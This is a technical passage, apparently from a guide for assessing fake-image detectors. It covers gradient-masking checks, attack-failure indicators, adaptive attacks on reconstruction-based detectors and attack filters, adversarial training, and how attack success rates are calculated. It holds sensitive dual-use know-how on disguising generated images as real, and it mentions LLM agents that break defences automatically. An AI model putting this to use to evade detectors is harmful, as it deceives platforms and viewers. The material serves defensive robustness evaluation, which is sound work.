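| MobileNet, Stable Diffusion | 58.9% | 59.0% | 97.1% |
| CNNSpot, StyleGAN2 faces | 67.5% | 67.5% | 100% |
| MobileNet, StyleGAN2 faces | 60.4% | 60.4% | 100% |

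An assessor who used only the plain attack would have concluded that CNNSpot resisted nearly half the attacks on the ProGAN set. To look for the cause, Diao and colleagues plotted CNNSpot's gradients on 500 attacked images. Without a random start, most values clustered around zero. Adding a random start to the momentum attack produced larger gradients, and the attack's average success rate against other detectors rose from 40.4% to 58.6%.

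Diao and colleagues conclude that the detectors mask their gradients. Since their attacks used cross-entropy, a likely cause is the rounding problem described earlier, which makes the gradient exactly zero at margins above about 17.3. An attack that starts there can't change the image, and momentum doesn't help because there are no earlier gradients to accumulate. This would explain why the first two columns are almost identical.

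A random start might lower the margin from 18 to 17, where the gradient is tiny but no longer zero. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so it would still take a full step. If this explanation is right, the problem is the choice of loss, and attacking the raw margin from the unaltered image should work too. Diao and colleagues did not report that test, but an assessor can easily run it.

### Four checks on a low success rate

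Athalye and colleagues list warning signs of masked gradients, and an assessor can turn these signs into checks. The invented figures below are for two detectors that look equally robust at 8/255.

| Test on 200 fakes | Robust detector | Detector with masked gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Main attack, 8/255 | 6% | 6% |
| Main attack, 16/255 | 21% | 7% |
| Main attack, no limit | 100% | 9% |
| Surrogate attack, 8/255 | 2% | 38% |
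| Main attack, 8/255, ten times the steps and 20 restarts | 7% | 17% |
| Best of 100,000 random changes, 8/255 | 0.5% | 11% |

The attack's success rate should rise with the budget and come close to 100% when the budget is very large. With no limit, the attacker can turn a fake into any picture, including a photograph that the detector already labels "real". A budget of 128/255 is enough to turn every picture into the same flat grey. The detector can give that grey picture only one label, which will be wrong either for all the fakes or for all the photographs.

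This check needs a separate attack run at each budget. The main test counts a success at a small budget as a success at larger ones too, which would hide a success rate that stalls or falls as the budget grows.

An attacker with full access to a detector can also run a black-box attack on it, so the best white-box result should be at least as good as the best black-box result. Diao and colleagues' results on faces fail this check. The plain white-box attack fooled the MobileNet detector on 60.4% of images, while a PGD attack built on CNNSpot, with no access to the MobileNet detector, fooled it on 99.9%.

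If the attack has already found nearly all the flips it can, running it with more steps and restarts should add very few. A large gain means the first success rate was too low, and the assessor should keep increasing both until the rate levels off. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) cites two published defences whose developers had tested them with only seven and ten steps of PGD.

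**Random noise.** Noise within the budget should do far worse than the attack, as it did in the RAID benchmark. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying at least 100,000 random changes per image. If any of them flips a label that the gradient attack could not, the gradient attack is missing flips. At 100,000 changes each, testing all 920 fakes would take 92 million queries, and testing a sample of 50 would take five million. None of these queries requires a gradient.

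A detector can pass all four checks and still have masked gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that inject random noise into the network. They object that researchers had begun to treat the absence of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs as proof that gradients were not masked, although the signs do not cover every known case. Failing a check is therefore much stronger evidence that gradients are masked than passing one is that they are not.

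### Finding out why an attack failed

The four checks show that something is wrong but often don't identify the fault. Pintor and colleagues propose six indicators, each tied to a particular fault, that software can calculate for every image.

| Indicator | Sign of trouble | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or calculating it causes an error | Use BPDA |
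| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the image | Average the gradient over random changes |
| Silent success | The last image fails, but an earlier one flipped the label | Return the best image |
| Incomplete optimization | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement | Use more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The image fools the model used to build the attack, but not the actual detector | Include every component in the attack |
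| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even without a budget | Change the loss |

The first two need only a small sample of images, and the assessor should calculate them before the main attack, because either fault would waste the whole run. The next three use the attack's own records. If none of them explains the failures, the assessor runs the attack without a budget on another small sample. Pintor and colleagues compare the procedure to software testing, which finds known kinds of faults but can't show that a program has none.

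The second indicator divides the change in the loss by the loss at the original image. If the loss is the raw margin, an image close to the boundary can trigger the indicator even though its gradient is good. The fifth indicator is especially useful when a system prepares images before scoring them. If an assessor left the example detector's resizing step out of the attack, the resulting images would fool the network but not the full detector when uploaded.

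Pintor and colleagues also found a fault in AutoAttack that affects transfer tests. When AutoAttack fails to fool the surrogate, it returns the original image, even though the altered image that came closest to fooling the surrogate might have fooled the target. This fault can't have affected the transfer results of Mamede and colleagues much, because AutoAttack succeeded on over 99.7% of fakes against their surrogates.

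Faulty attack software is common enough that assessors should test it before relying on it. In *AttackBench*, Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each up to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They scored each implementation against the combined result of all of them, which counts as 100%, and the best came close. Among attacks that change as few values as possible, σ-zero scored 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNet. Among l2 attacks on CIFAR-10, DDN and Auto-PGD both scored 92.9%.

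The worst implementations failed the most basic check, which is whether an attack can flip every image when the size of the change is unlimited. In the l-infinity tests on CIFAR-10, one library's version of an attack called BB flipped only 42.9% of the images under this condition, while Auto-PGD flipped all of them. An assessor who had run only that version of BB could have concluded that the network was robust when the attack was at fault.

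Cinà and colleagues also report five programming errors, including two that cause crashes. The original BB program crashes unless every starting image is already misclassified, and one library's DeepFool crashes on certain labels. Default settings can do more damage than crashes, which are easy to notice, because the program still returns a plausible number. One library's Auto-PGD starts five times instead of once, which uses up the allowed passes sooner. On one set of tests, that library's version scored about 26%, compared with 90.9% for the original program.

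An assessor can catch many of these problems with a positive control. Before attacking the product, the assessor runs the same attack software on an ordinary detector that other attacks already fool. If the attack fails there, a low success rate on the product is little evidence that the product is robust.

### Attacking what the detector measures

Some attacks have useful gradients and working code but optimise the wrong quantity. An adaptive attack avoids this because the attacker designs it for the particular detector and its defences. Reconstruction-based detectors are a good example because they have no trained classifier.

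The simplest of them, AEROBLADE, passes an image x through an image generator's autoencoder, whose encoder E compresses the image and whose decoder D rebuilds it. It then compares x with the rebuilt copy D(E(x)), usually using LPIPS. The autoencoder tends to rebuild the generator's own images more accurately than photographs.

Attack software usually expects a classifier, so an assessor might use it on a trained detector and test whether the attacked images also fool AEROBLADE. When Diao and colleagues did this with CNNSpot as the surrogate, their strongest attack lowered AEROBLADE's average precision, a measure of how well it ranks fakes above photographs, from 80.0% to 43.1%. This large drop was a side effect, because the attack targeted the classifier's output and its objective did not involve reconstruction. If the attack had failed, the assessor would have learned very little about whether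 reconstruction is a sound basis for detection.

Demchenko and colleagues attacked the reconstruction itself in two ways:

- The latent attack maximises ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖, the distance between the compressed versions of the altered and original images.
- The pixel attack maximises LPIPS(x + δ, D(E(x + δ))), the distance between the altered image and its copy.

The test set contained 300 fakes from three generators and 100 photographs, and only the fakes were altered. At a budget of 3/255 or 4/255, the AUROC of all three detectors generally fell to 0.5 or below. The pixel attack was stronger than the latent attack but left more visible traces. In one comparison at 3/255, its LPIPS distance from the original image was about 0.38, compared with 0.24 for the latent attack.

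The attacker needs no inside access, because the encoders and decoders of open generators are public and the attacker knows which generator made the fake. Attacks built on one generator's autoencoder also worked when the detector used another's. Fakes from closed commercial generators may be harder to disguise, because the attacker can't obtain the matching autoencoder.

An attack's strength still depends on how closely it matches the detector's measurement. When Demchenko and colleagues replaced LPIPS with the mean squared error, the attack became considerably weaker. The other two detectors, HFI and RDD, looked more robust than AEROBLADE, but the attacks did not target their full scores. HFI takes the image's reconstruction error and subtracts that of a blurred copy, so an attack that raises both errors partly cancels its own effect.

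Under the latent attack, HFI's AUROC with one autoencoder levelled off at about 0.4 after a budget of 4/255, then rose slightly as the budget grew. This is a warning sign that the attack was weaker than it could have been. A fully adaptive attack on HFI would maximise the difference between the two errors.

RDD can also use a second score, which measures how well the generator denoises the compressed image. This score separated attacked fakes from photographs better as the perturbation grew. It made the latent attack noticeably less effective but helped much less against the pixel attack. An attack on the full version would have to include the second score in its objective.

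### Filters that look for attacks

A developer can also leave the detector as it is and add a filter that flags attacked images. To pass off a fake, the attacker then needs a single image that the detector labels "real" and the filter doesn't flag, so testing the detector and filter separately is not enough.

In this example, the linear detector has the margin 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.9, the fake is at (0.9, 0.3), and the budget is 0.2 per pixel. A filter flags any image whose two values add up to less than 0.9, so the filter's margin is 0.9 − (x₁ + x₂), which is positive for flagged images.

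| Attack | Change | Detector's margin | Filter's margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 1.000 | −0.300 | "fake" |
| On the detector only | (−0.2, −0.2) | −0.400 | 0.100 | "real", but flagged |
| On both together | (−0.075, −0.2) | −0.025 | −0.025 | "real", not flagged |

The ordinary attack pushes the detector's margin as low as possible and triggers the filter. The joint attack lowers whichever of the two margins is larger, so it gives up some success against the detector to stay below the filter's threshold. This filter would seem to catch every attacked image if it were tested only against the ordinary attack.

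*VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) presents a filter for a CLIP-based classifier of everyday objects. The filter flagged 99.97% of successful 40-step PGD attacks and raised only 27 false alarms on 100,000 normal images. It also caught at least 99.48% of successful attacks of four other kinds, including AutoAttack. All five attacks aimed only to fool the classifier, and Wan and Yang limit their conclusion to such attacks.

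Their filter raises an alarm only if both of its tests on CLIP's internal features are positive. This keeps false alarms low, but an attacker has to defeat only one of the tests. Both are smooth functions of the image, so an attacker with full access could add them to the attack's objective and calculate their gradients. An assessor would need to know how often that joint attack succeeds.

The filter may even help an attacker who wants a real photograph labeled fake. If an operator treats flagged photographs as suspicious, triggering the filter may be enough to discredit the photograph.

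The same reasoning applies to defences built into the detector. Shahjahan, Mannan and colleagues observe in *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (2026) that existing attacks leave certain statistics of an image's fine noise largely uncontrolled, particularly kurtosis, which measures how often extreme values occur. Adding such statistics to one detector, along with other changes, raised its accuracy under attack from 81.9% to 97.15%. This gain is against current attacks, and a future attacker could try to control kurtosis too, so an adaptive test should use an attack that penalises changes in it.

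### Automating adaptive attacks

Designing an adaptive attack normally takes an expert who reads the defence's code and works out which part to target. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents built on large language models could do this on their own. The paper's agent broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of defences from real research code. With a stronger model, it broke more of the real defences (21%) but fewer of the exercises (54%), so success on exercises was a poor guide to success on real code.

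These figures date from March 2025 and probably understate what agents can do at the end of 2026. Even those figures make it unsafe to assume that only a specialist would tailor an attack to a detector's defence. An agent could be a cheap way for an assessor to run more attacks, but its failed attacks would need the same checks as a human's.

### What hardening can achieve

Adversarial training is the best-established way to make a network more robust. For each batch of training images, the developer attacks the current network with PGD and then adjusts the weights to label the attacked images correctly. In mathematical terms, the developer looks for weights that minimise the average of

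max L(x + δ, y) over all changes δ within the budget,

where L is the loss and y the correct label. With seven PGD steps per batch, training takes about eight gradient calculations where ordinary training takes one. Athalye and colleagues found no sign of masked gradients in the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues.

The method has worked less well on fake-image detectors. When Diao and colleagues applied it to CNNSpot with ProGAN images, accuracy was 50.6% on clean images and 49.9% under attack. A detector that gives every image the same label would also score 50% on a balanced test, and no attack could lower that score, so the small gap is not evidence of robustness. A variant of the method left UnivFD with 95.5% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack. Diao and colleagues suspect that detectors rely on fragile traces of image generation, which collapse once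 training includes attacks.

Training on blurred and compressed images is simpler but offers little protection. When Diao and colleagues raised the share of these images from 10% to 50%, the success rate of PGD against one detector fell from 99.3% to 87.3%, and that of their own attack fell from 100% to 99.2%.

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) report better results with a different procedure in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*. They trained five deepfake detectors on images from FaceForensics++, 80% of them clean and 20% attacked in advance. They then tested the detectors on that dataset and on Celeb-DF-V2, with a budget of 9/255. The table gives the average share of attacked images that the detectors mislabelled. "Same design" means that the attacker's surrogate had the same architecture as the target.

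| Training | Same design, same dataset | Other design, same dataset | Same design, new dataset | Other design, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| Three attacks, built on the same design | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| Three attacks, built on several designs | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

Adversarial training helped greatly on the training dataset, but on the new one, both kinds left the detectors slightly worse than ordinary training did. Even the best of the 11 strategies tested lowered the error rate for the same design on the new dataset only from 53.0% to 47.5%. Adversarial training did not harm performance on clean images. With three attacks built on the same design, the average AUROC went from 0.954 to 0.951 on the first dataset and from 0.798 to 0.821 on the second.

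The error rates include images that the detectors would have mislabelled without any attack. The new dataset probably had many of these, given the lower clean AUROC, so its error rates are a poor measure of the attacks' effect.

The 1.1% figure also doesn't show how the hardened detectors would fare against a new white-box attack, because Serrano and colleagues built the test attacks on the ordinary versions of the detectors rather than the hardened ones. The hardened detectors may have learned to recognise particular attacks. Those trained only on PGD images mislabelled at most 0.3% of PGD images built on the same design, but 7–43% of FGSM images.

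Mavali and colleagues instead tried hardening the image model that the detector is built on. They replaced the CLIP model in UnivFD with RobustCLIP, a version that other researchers had adversarially trained to keep its internal features stable when an image changes slightly, and retrained only the final layer. The two hardened versions differ in the budget used to train RobustCLIP. The table shows their results against the diverse-input attack, the strongest in the study, at 8/255. The last two columns give the share of fakes caught at a 5% false positive rate.

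| Detector | AUROC, clean | AUROC, attacked | AUROC, attacked and compressed | Fakes caught, clean | Fakes caught, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 0.914 | 0.001 | 0.060 | 65.9% | 0% |
| Hardened at 2/255 | 0.883 | 0.605 | 0.757 | 62.4% | 16.9% |
| Hardened at 4/255 | 0.844 | 0.722 | 0.772 | 54.4% | 29.7% |

This is a real improvement, because the attack had almost completely inverted the original detector's ranking. However, the more robust version has a lower clean AUROC (0.844, down from 0.914) and catches about 11 percentage points fewer clean fakes than the original. Under attack, it still misses about 70% of fakes. Mavali and colleagues describe the experiment as a preliminary demonstration, not the best available defence.

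The success of the diverse-input attack depends on its surrogates. An attacker who built them on RobustCLIP might do much better, since attacks on one CLIP-based detector often fool others. The 0.722 is therefore an estimate for an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

If the owner of the example detector hardens version 2.3, the assessor has to treat the result as a new detector. Its scores will have shifted, so the threshold of 0.31 no longer guarantees a 5% false positive rate, and the assessor has to repeat the clean check. The assessor also has to build new attacks on the new weights, because reusing the images that fooled version 2.3 would test only whether the update blocks old attacks.

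## Turning attacked images into success rates and other summary figures

After an attack, the assessor has two score-and-label pairs for every image, one from before the attack and one from after. The several ways of summarizing these results can give quite different figures for the same images, and researchers use the name "attack success rate" for at least three different calculations.

### One run, seven figures

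Suppose an assessor tests a detector on 1,000 fakes and 1,000 photographs, and attacks only the fakes. At a threshold that gives a 5% false positive rate, the detector catches 900 of the fakes before the attack. The attack flips 630 of those to "real", and the 100 it had already missed stay missed. AUROC falls from 0.97 to 0.40.

| Figure | Calculation | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
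| Attack success rate (ASR) | 630 / 900 | 70% | The 100 fakes missed anyway |
| Error rate over all fakes | 730 / 1,000 | 73% | How many errors the attack caused |
| Robust accuracy on fakes | 270 / 1,000 | 27% | How many errors the attack caused |
| Accuracy drop on fakes | 90% − 27% | 63 points | The accuracy before the attack |
| AUROC under attack | Share of fake-photograph pairs in which the fake scores higher | 0.40 | The threshold and the clean AUROC |
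| Relative AUROC drop | (0.97 − 0.40) / 0.97 | 58.8% | The threshold and the number of flips |
| True positive rate at a 5% false positive rate | 270 / 1,000 | 27% | The clean rate, and results at other thresholds |

The first four figures are closely related. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) defines clean accuracy, ASR and accuracy under attack side by side, and attacks only the images that the model first labels correctly. The third figure then follows from the other two:

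robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − ASR) = 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27

This formula can underestimate the ASR if the assessor attacks every image, because some wrong labels may become right. If the attack changed the labels of 20 of the 100 missed fakes to "fake", robust accuracy would be 29% and the accuracy drop 61 points. Dividing 61 by 90 gives an estimated ASR of 67.8%, although the attack still flipped 70% of the fakes that the detector had caught. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared the estimated and actual rates for 36 classifiers and 19 attacks. The estimate was 3.09 percentage points too low on average.

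Including the unattacked photographs makes the detector look much better. It labels 950 of them correctly both before and after the attack, so its accuracy over all 2,000 images falls only from 92.5% to 61%.

The last figure in the table matches robust accuracy because the photographs, and therefore the threshold, stay the same. The two can differ widely when the attack also changes photographs. When Mavali and colleagues tested the commercial detector HIVE, it caught more fakes on one dataset at its suggested threshold after they doubled the attack budget to 8/255. But at a 5% false positive rate, the same doubling reduced the share it caught from 52% to 30%.

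At the suggested threshold, HIVE wrongly flagged about 31% of the attacked photographs. Lowering that rate to 5% requires a higher threshold, which fewer fakes reach. The figures at the suggested threshold are closer to what users would experience.

### Three meanings of "attack success rate"

Mavali and colleagues leave ASR out of their study because, they argue, a high ASR can result from either a powerful attack or a detector that was already weak. They instead report AUROC, accuracy and the true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate.

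The objection is correct when the rate is calculated over all test images. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) divides the number of wrong labels under attack by the number of all test images, and Cinà and colleagues also divide by all images. By that definition, the ASR in the example is 73%, but it would be 10% even if the attack did nothing. For a detector that missed 40% of clean fakes, it would start at 40%.

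Mamede and colleagues count only the fakes that the target labelled correctly before the attack, so that existing errors don't count as successes. An attack that changes nothing then has a success rate of 0% against any detector, however weak. *RobustBlack* (2024) prefers attack success rate to robust accuracy for a similar reason, and notes that the two add up to 100% for a model with perfect clean accuracy. Even with success rates calculated this way, comparisons between detectors can mislead.

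| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught before the attack | 900 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 |
| Flipped by the attack | 630 | 250 |
| ASR | 70% | 50% |
| All fakes labelled "real" under attack | 73% | 75% |

Detector B has the lower ASR but lets more fakes through. The 500 fakes it catches may be the easy ones, with large margins, whereas A's 900 include harder ones. An assessor can make the comparison fairer by also calculating both rates on the fakes that both detectors catch.

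AUROC under attack has the same weakness that Mavali and colleagues see in ASR. A value of 0.60 could come from a strong attack on a detector that started at 0.97 or from a useless attack on one that started at 0.60. Mavali and colleagues therefore also report clean AUROC, and in their charts they divide the drop by the clean value. An assessor who reports ASR can similarly give the clean detection rate next to it.

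In RAID, Eddoubi and colleagues use the name for the relative AUROC drop, so the example run would have a rate of 58.8%. They avoid measures that need a threshold because the detectors' thresholds are not calibrated for RAID's images. That is a sensible reason to choose AUROC, but the name could lead readers to mistake the result for the share of images flipped. Unlike a share of images, this rate can be negative. One of RAID's rates is −4.5% because an attack built on one detector slightly improved another's AUROC.

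The relative drop also gives different values to attacks that leave a detector at chance, depending on its clean AUROC. Falling to 0.5 is a 50% drop from a clean AUROC of 1.0 but only a 17% drop from 0.6.

### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the images, so it can be high even when the labels are nearly useless. In *REALIS*, the detector LASTED had an AUROC of 0.81 on unattacked images but caught only 12% of the fakes at a threshold of 0.5, because it scored almost all images, real and generated, below that threshold.

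An attack can lower a detector's accuracy without lowering its AUROC. When Mavali and colleagues ran their query attack on the detector Corvi, its accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 fell from 70.7% to 64.5%, but its AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.864, a relative increase of 1.2%. AUROC can also fall without any label changing, if the scores of attacked fakes drop below those of some real photographs wrongly flagged as fake but stay above the threshold.

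AUROC also depends on whether the attacker changes one class or both. The eight images used earlier show how much. The fakes have logits of 2.5, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.6, the photographs have logits of 0.8, −0.5, −1.1 and −2.0, and the threshold is 0. Suppose an attack can move any logit by 1.

| Images attacked | AUROC | Correct fakes flipped | Correct photographs flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | – | – |
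| Fakes only | 0.63 | 1 of 3 | – |
| Fakes and photographs | 0.38 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

In the last two rows, each fake is attacked in the same way and the same one flips, but AUROC is above chance when only the fakes are attacked and below chance when the real images are attacked too. Attacking both classes moves the two scores in each real-fake pair towards each other. An attack on the fakes alone would have to move their logits by 2 to have the same effect on AUROC.

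Demchenko et al. attacked only fakes, whereas Mavali et al. and Eddoubi et al. attacked both fakes and real photographs. If the detectors started out equally good, an AUROC of 0.5 therefore indicates a stronger attack in the first study than in the other two. Attacking only fakes is closer to the usual threat, because someone who passes off generated pictures as real has no control over other people's photographs. An assessor who attacks both classes can calculate AUROC separately for attacked fakes against clean photographs and for clean fakes against attacked photographs.

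### When every image gets the same label

On a test set with equal numbers of fakes and photographs, an accuracy of 50% may mean that the detector is guessing or that it gives every image the same label, getting all of one class right and all of the other wrong.

In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) attacked DIRE, LaRE² and AEROBLADE, three detectors that rely on reconstruction error. They tried to flip labels in both directions, using 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images for each of four generators and a budget of 8/255. With full access to the detectors, they cut accuracy to nearly 0%, so both classes flipped. When they built the attack on a different detector, trained on a different generator's images, accuracy was close to 50%.

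| Surrogate | Target | Average accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| DIRE | LaRE² | 50.4% |
| DIRE | AEROBLADE | 50.0% |
| LaRE² | DIRE | 52.0% |
| LaRE² | AEROBLADE | 50.0% |
| AEROBLADE | DIRE | 49.3% |
| AEROBLADE | LaRE² | 49.9% |

AEROBLADE's accuracy was 50.00% with a standard deviation of 0.00 across the combinations of generators. Random guessing on 10,000 images would typically miss 50% by about half a percentage point each time, so this result suggests that the detector gave every image the same label. Jiang and colleagues call this "deterministic collapse" and report that the attacked detectors put the images overwhelmingly into one category.

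To find the cause, Jiang and colleagues gave the detectors images of pure random noise. AEROBLADE labelled all of them "real", and a version of DIRE trained on images from the generator ADM labelled all of them "fake". They conclude that the attack makes images unrecognisable to the detector, which then gives a default label. This evidence is indirect, since a picture altered by at most 8/255 looks nothing like noise. The explanation is still plausible for AEROBLADE, because that detector labels an image "real" whenever its autoencoder rebuilds the image badly.

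When accuracy is 50% because the detector gives every image the same label, the practical consequences depend on which label it gives. Labelling everything "real" lets every fake through, which is the worst outcome for a platform that screens uploads, while labelling everything "fake" stops every fake but discredits every genuine photograph. In both cases the success rate is 100% in one direction and 0% in the other, so an assessor who reports the two directions separately can see that the detector is giving every image the same label.

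Even the 50% depends on the mix of images. RAID contains four fakes for every photograph, so a detector that labelled everything "fake" would be right 80% of the time, and one that labelled everything "real" would be right 20%.

When a study reports only accuracy and AUROC, a mismatch between them can reveal the problem. Mavali and colleagues measured 49.8% accuracy for Corvi under the diverse-input attack and heavy degradation, which looks like guessing. But its AUROC was 0.225, so photographs usually scored higher than fakes. Both figures are possible if nearly all the scores were on the same side of the threshold.

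**The F1 score can also hide a failure on one class.** It combines precision (the share of images given a label that belong to that class) with recall (the share of images in that class that get the label), and it covers only one of the two classes. *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures* (2025) reports that an FGSM attack lowered a detector's accuracy to 44.7% and its F1 score to 0.60, with real images as the class of interest. On a balanced set, a detector that called every image "real" would score 0.67 by that measure, but 0 if fakes were the class of interest. A PGD attack in the same study made the detector label every generated image "real", while it still labeled thousands of real images correctly.

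Accuracy can also rank two attacks in the wrong order. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) tested attacks that change only a band at the bottom of the image.

| Attack | AUROC | Accuracy | Fakes labelled "real" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.996 | 97.0% | 5.5% |
| Separate change for each image | 0.705 | 88.5% | 78.0% |
| One change for all images | 0.923 | 82.5% | 34.5% |

The separate changes let through more than twice as many fakes as the shared change, but the shared change lowers accuracy more. If both figures come from the same threshold, a detector that misses 78% of fakes can reach 88.5% accuracy only when fakes make up less than 15% of the images. With equal numbers of real and fake images, its accuracy could not exceed 61%.

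Some detectors label almost every image as real even before an attack. In *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026), seven detectors labelled 96.2–99.5% of real images correctly but only 0.1–5.5% of generated ones. Out of 1,000 generated images, such a detector would label only 1 to 55 correctly, which is too few to calculate a useful success rate for attacks that flip those labels.

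Averaging the two directions is also misleading when the detector works well. Suppose the assessor in the example also attacks the 950 correctly labelled photographs and flips 190 of them, or 20%. Pooling the two tests gives 820 flips in 1,850 images, or 44%, which is far below the 70% rate for the fakes and more than twice the rate for the photographs.

### From one budget to a curve

The 70% in the example applies to one budget, say 8/255. A security evaluation curve gives the result at every budget. Some researchers plot the success rate, which rises with the budget, and others plot robust accuracy, which falls. Suppose the example run gives these results:

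| Budget | Caught fakes flipped | ASR | Robust accuracy on fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 90% |
| 1/255 | 90 | 10% | 81% |
| 2/255 | 210 | 23% | 69% |
| 4/255 | 430 | 48% | 47% |
| 8/255 | 630 | 70% | 27% |
| 16/255 | 810 | 90% | 9% |

The assessor can summarise the robust accuracy curve in one number by dividing the area under it by the largest budget. With straight lines between the measured points, this gives an average robust accuracy of 53% for budgets up to 8/255 and 36% for budgets up to 16/255, so the average means little unless the report also gives the largest budget.

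Cinà and colleagues warn that areas for different models are not directly comparable, because each curve starts at that model's clean accuracy. Dividing the example's 53% by its clean detection rate of 90% gives 59%, the average share of its correct labels that the detector keeps. This makes detectors with different starting points easier to compare, but two very different curves can still have the same area. For example, one detector might keep all its correct labels up to 4/255 and then lose them all, while another loses half at the smallest budget and no more after that. Both would have the same area up to 8/255.

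The **median flipping distance** is the budget at which half of the images have flipped. In the example, the attack flips 450 of the 900 caught fakes at about 4.4/255. Some researchers also include images that the detector mislabels before any attack and give them a distance of 0. The median over all 1,000 fakes is then about 3.7/255. An assessor who reports a median should therefore state which images it includes.

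*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) objects that some studies report the success rate at a fixed budget and others the median distance, which makes their results hard to compare. Publishing the robust accuracy curve solves this problem because readers can find both numbers on it. But a stronger attack makes the curve fall faster, so a comparison between detectors needs the same attack with the same number of steps and restarts.

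### Scores that combine success with image quality

Competitions often need one number to rank the attackers, so their organisers combine the success of an attack with a measure of image quality. Battiato, Casu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors*, describe a contest known as AADD-2025, in which 13 teams altered fakes to pass as real. The score adds up, over all detectors and all images,

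SSIM(original, altered) × (1 if the detector says "real", otherwise 0).

An altered image therefore adds its SSIM, which is at most 1, to the team's score for each detector it fools. There were 1,403 fakes and four detectors, so the highest possible score was 5,612. The top three teams scored 2,740, 2,709 and 2,679.

*Team RoMa @ AADD-2025* (Göller, Graner and colleagues, 2025) gives a breakdown for the third-placed team. The teams could access two of the detectors while building their attacks, and the organisers withheld the other two until the final evaluation.

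| Detector | Available to the teams | Fakes labelled "real" |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 98.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | Yes | 98.0% |
| Vision transformer | No | 3.2% |
| DenseNet-121 using frequency data | No | 3.9% |

The attack fooled the known detectors on nearly every image but hardly ever transferred to the hidden ones. An attack that fooled all four detectors on 51% of the images, with the same average SSIM of 0.93, would have received the same contest score, even though it would be a much greater threat to a private detector.

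The score also depends on image quality, so an attack that degrades images more needs more flips to reach the same score. Battiato and colleagues report SSIM values between 0.74 and 0.93 for the top teams. At an average SSIM of 0.74, an attack would need about 3,700 flips to match the winning score. The third-placed team came within 61 points of that score with 2,857 flips.

Ho and colleagues used the same rule to score attacks on the two known detectors. Their own attack fooled the detectors with about 99% of the fakes at an average SSIM of 0.69 and scored 1,921. A Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded with about 72% at an SSIM of 0.91 and scored 1,855. Whether the first attack is better depends on whether people would notice the damage to the images, and the formula doesn't measure this, especially since SSIM is a poor substitute for human viewers.

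The winners' method, described in *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (Pei, Ma and colleagues, 2025), alters the compressed version of each image inside an image generator instead of changing pixels directly. In their own transfer test, all the altered images fooled a DenseNet-121 detector, and their average SSIM was 0.78. An ordinary attack at 8/255 had almost the same SSIM but succeeded on only 15% of images. This comparison is much easier to interpret than the contest scores because image quality is about equal and success is reported separately.

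Changes to the rules make scores from different contests hard to compare. ACM Multimedia's 2026 contest, *2nd Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors*, added LPIPS to the scoring formula and compressed the altered images before scoring them. The winning score was 5,561.78, about twice the previous year's, but the test set, detectors and scoring rule had all changed.

*Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a third formula, used in the ImageCLEF 2026 contest. It multiplies image quality by a weighted average of evasion scores, with a weight of 0.7 for other participants' detectors and 0.3 for the organisers'. One team scored 0.62 for quality, 0.58 for evasion against participants' detectors and 0.90 for evasion against the organisers', which gave a final score of 0.42. Readers can't work out the three component scores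 from the final score alone.

An assessor does not need to rank contestants and so has little reason to merge the figures. It is simpler to set a minimum image quality before the test and count a flip only if the image meets it. The pixel budget in the example specification already works this way.

### How precise a success rate is

If the assessor repeated the example run with 900 other caught fakes from the same sources, the attack would probably not flip exactly 630 again. A confidence interval shows how large this chance variation could be. For a share p̂ of n images, the 95% Wilson interval is

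(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 630 of 900, this gives 66.9% to 72.9%. The simpler formula p̂ ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) gives nearly the same range, but it fails when an attack flips none or all of the images, because its width is then zero.

In Eddoubi and colleagues' small test of the commercial detector Sightengine, for example, the attack flipped the labels of all 33 fakes that the detector had caught. The simple formula would give a success rate of 100% with no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval runs from 89.6% to 100%.

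These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of images. They don't account for a better attack, which could flip many of the 270 fakes that this one failed to flip, or for fakes from generators missing from the test.

**Images that are not independent.** The formula assumes that the result for one image tells the assessor nothing about the next. RAID breaks this assumption because the four fakes for each photograph come from the same caption. If one of the four flips, the others may be more likely to flip too. For groups of m images, a common correction divides the number of images by

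1 + (m − 1) × r,

where r measures how similar the results are within a group, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If the 900 fakes came in groups of four and r were 0.3, they would be worth only about 474 independent images. The margin of error would grow from 3.0 to 4.1 percentage points. With r at 1, it would be 6.0.

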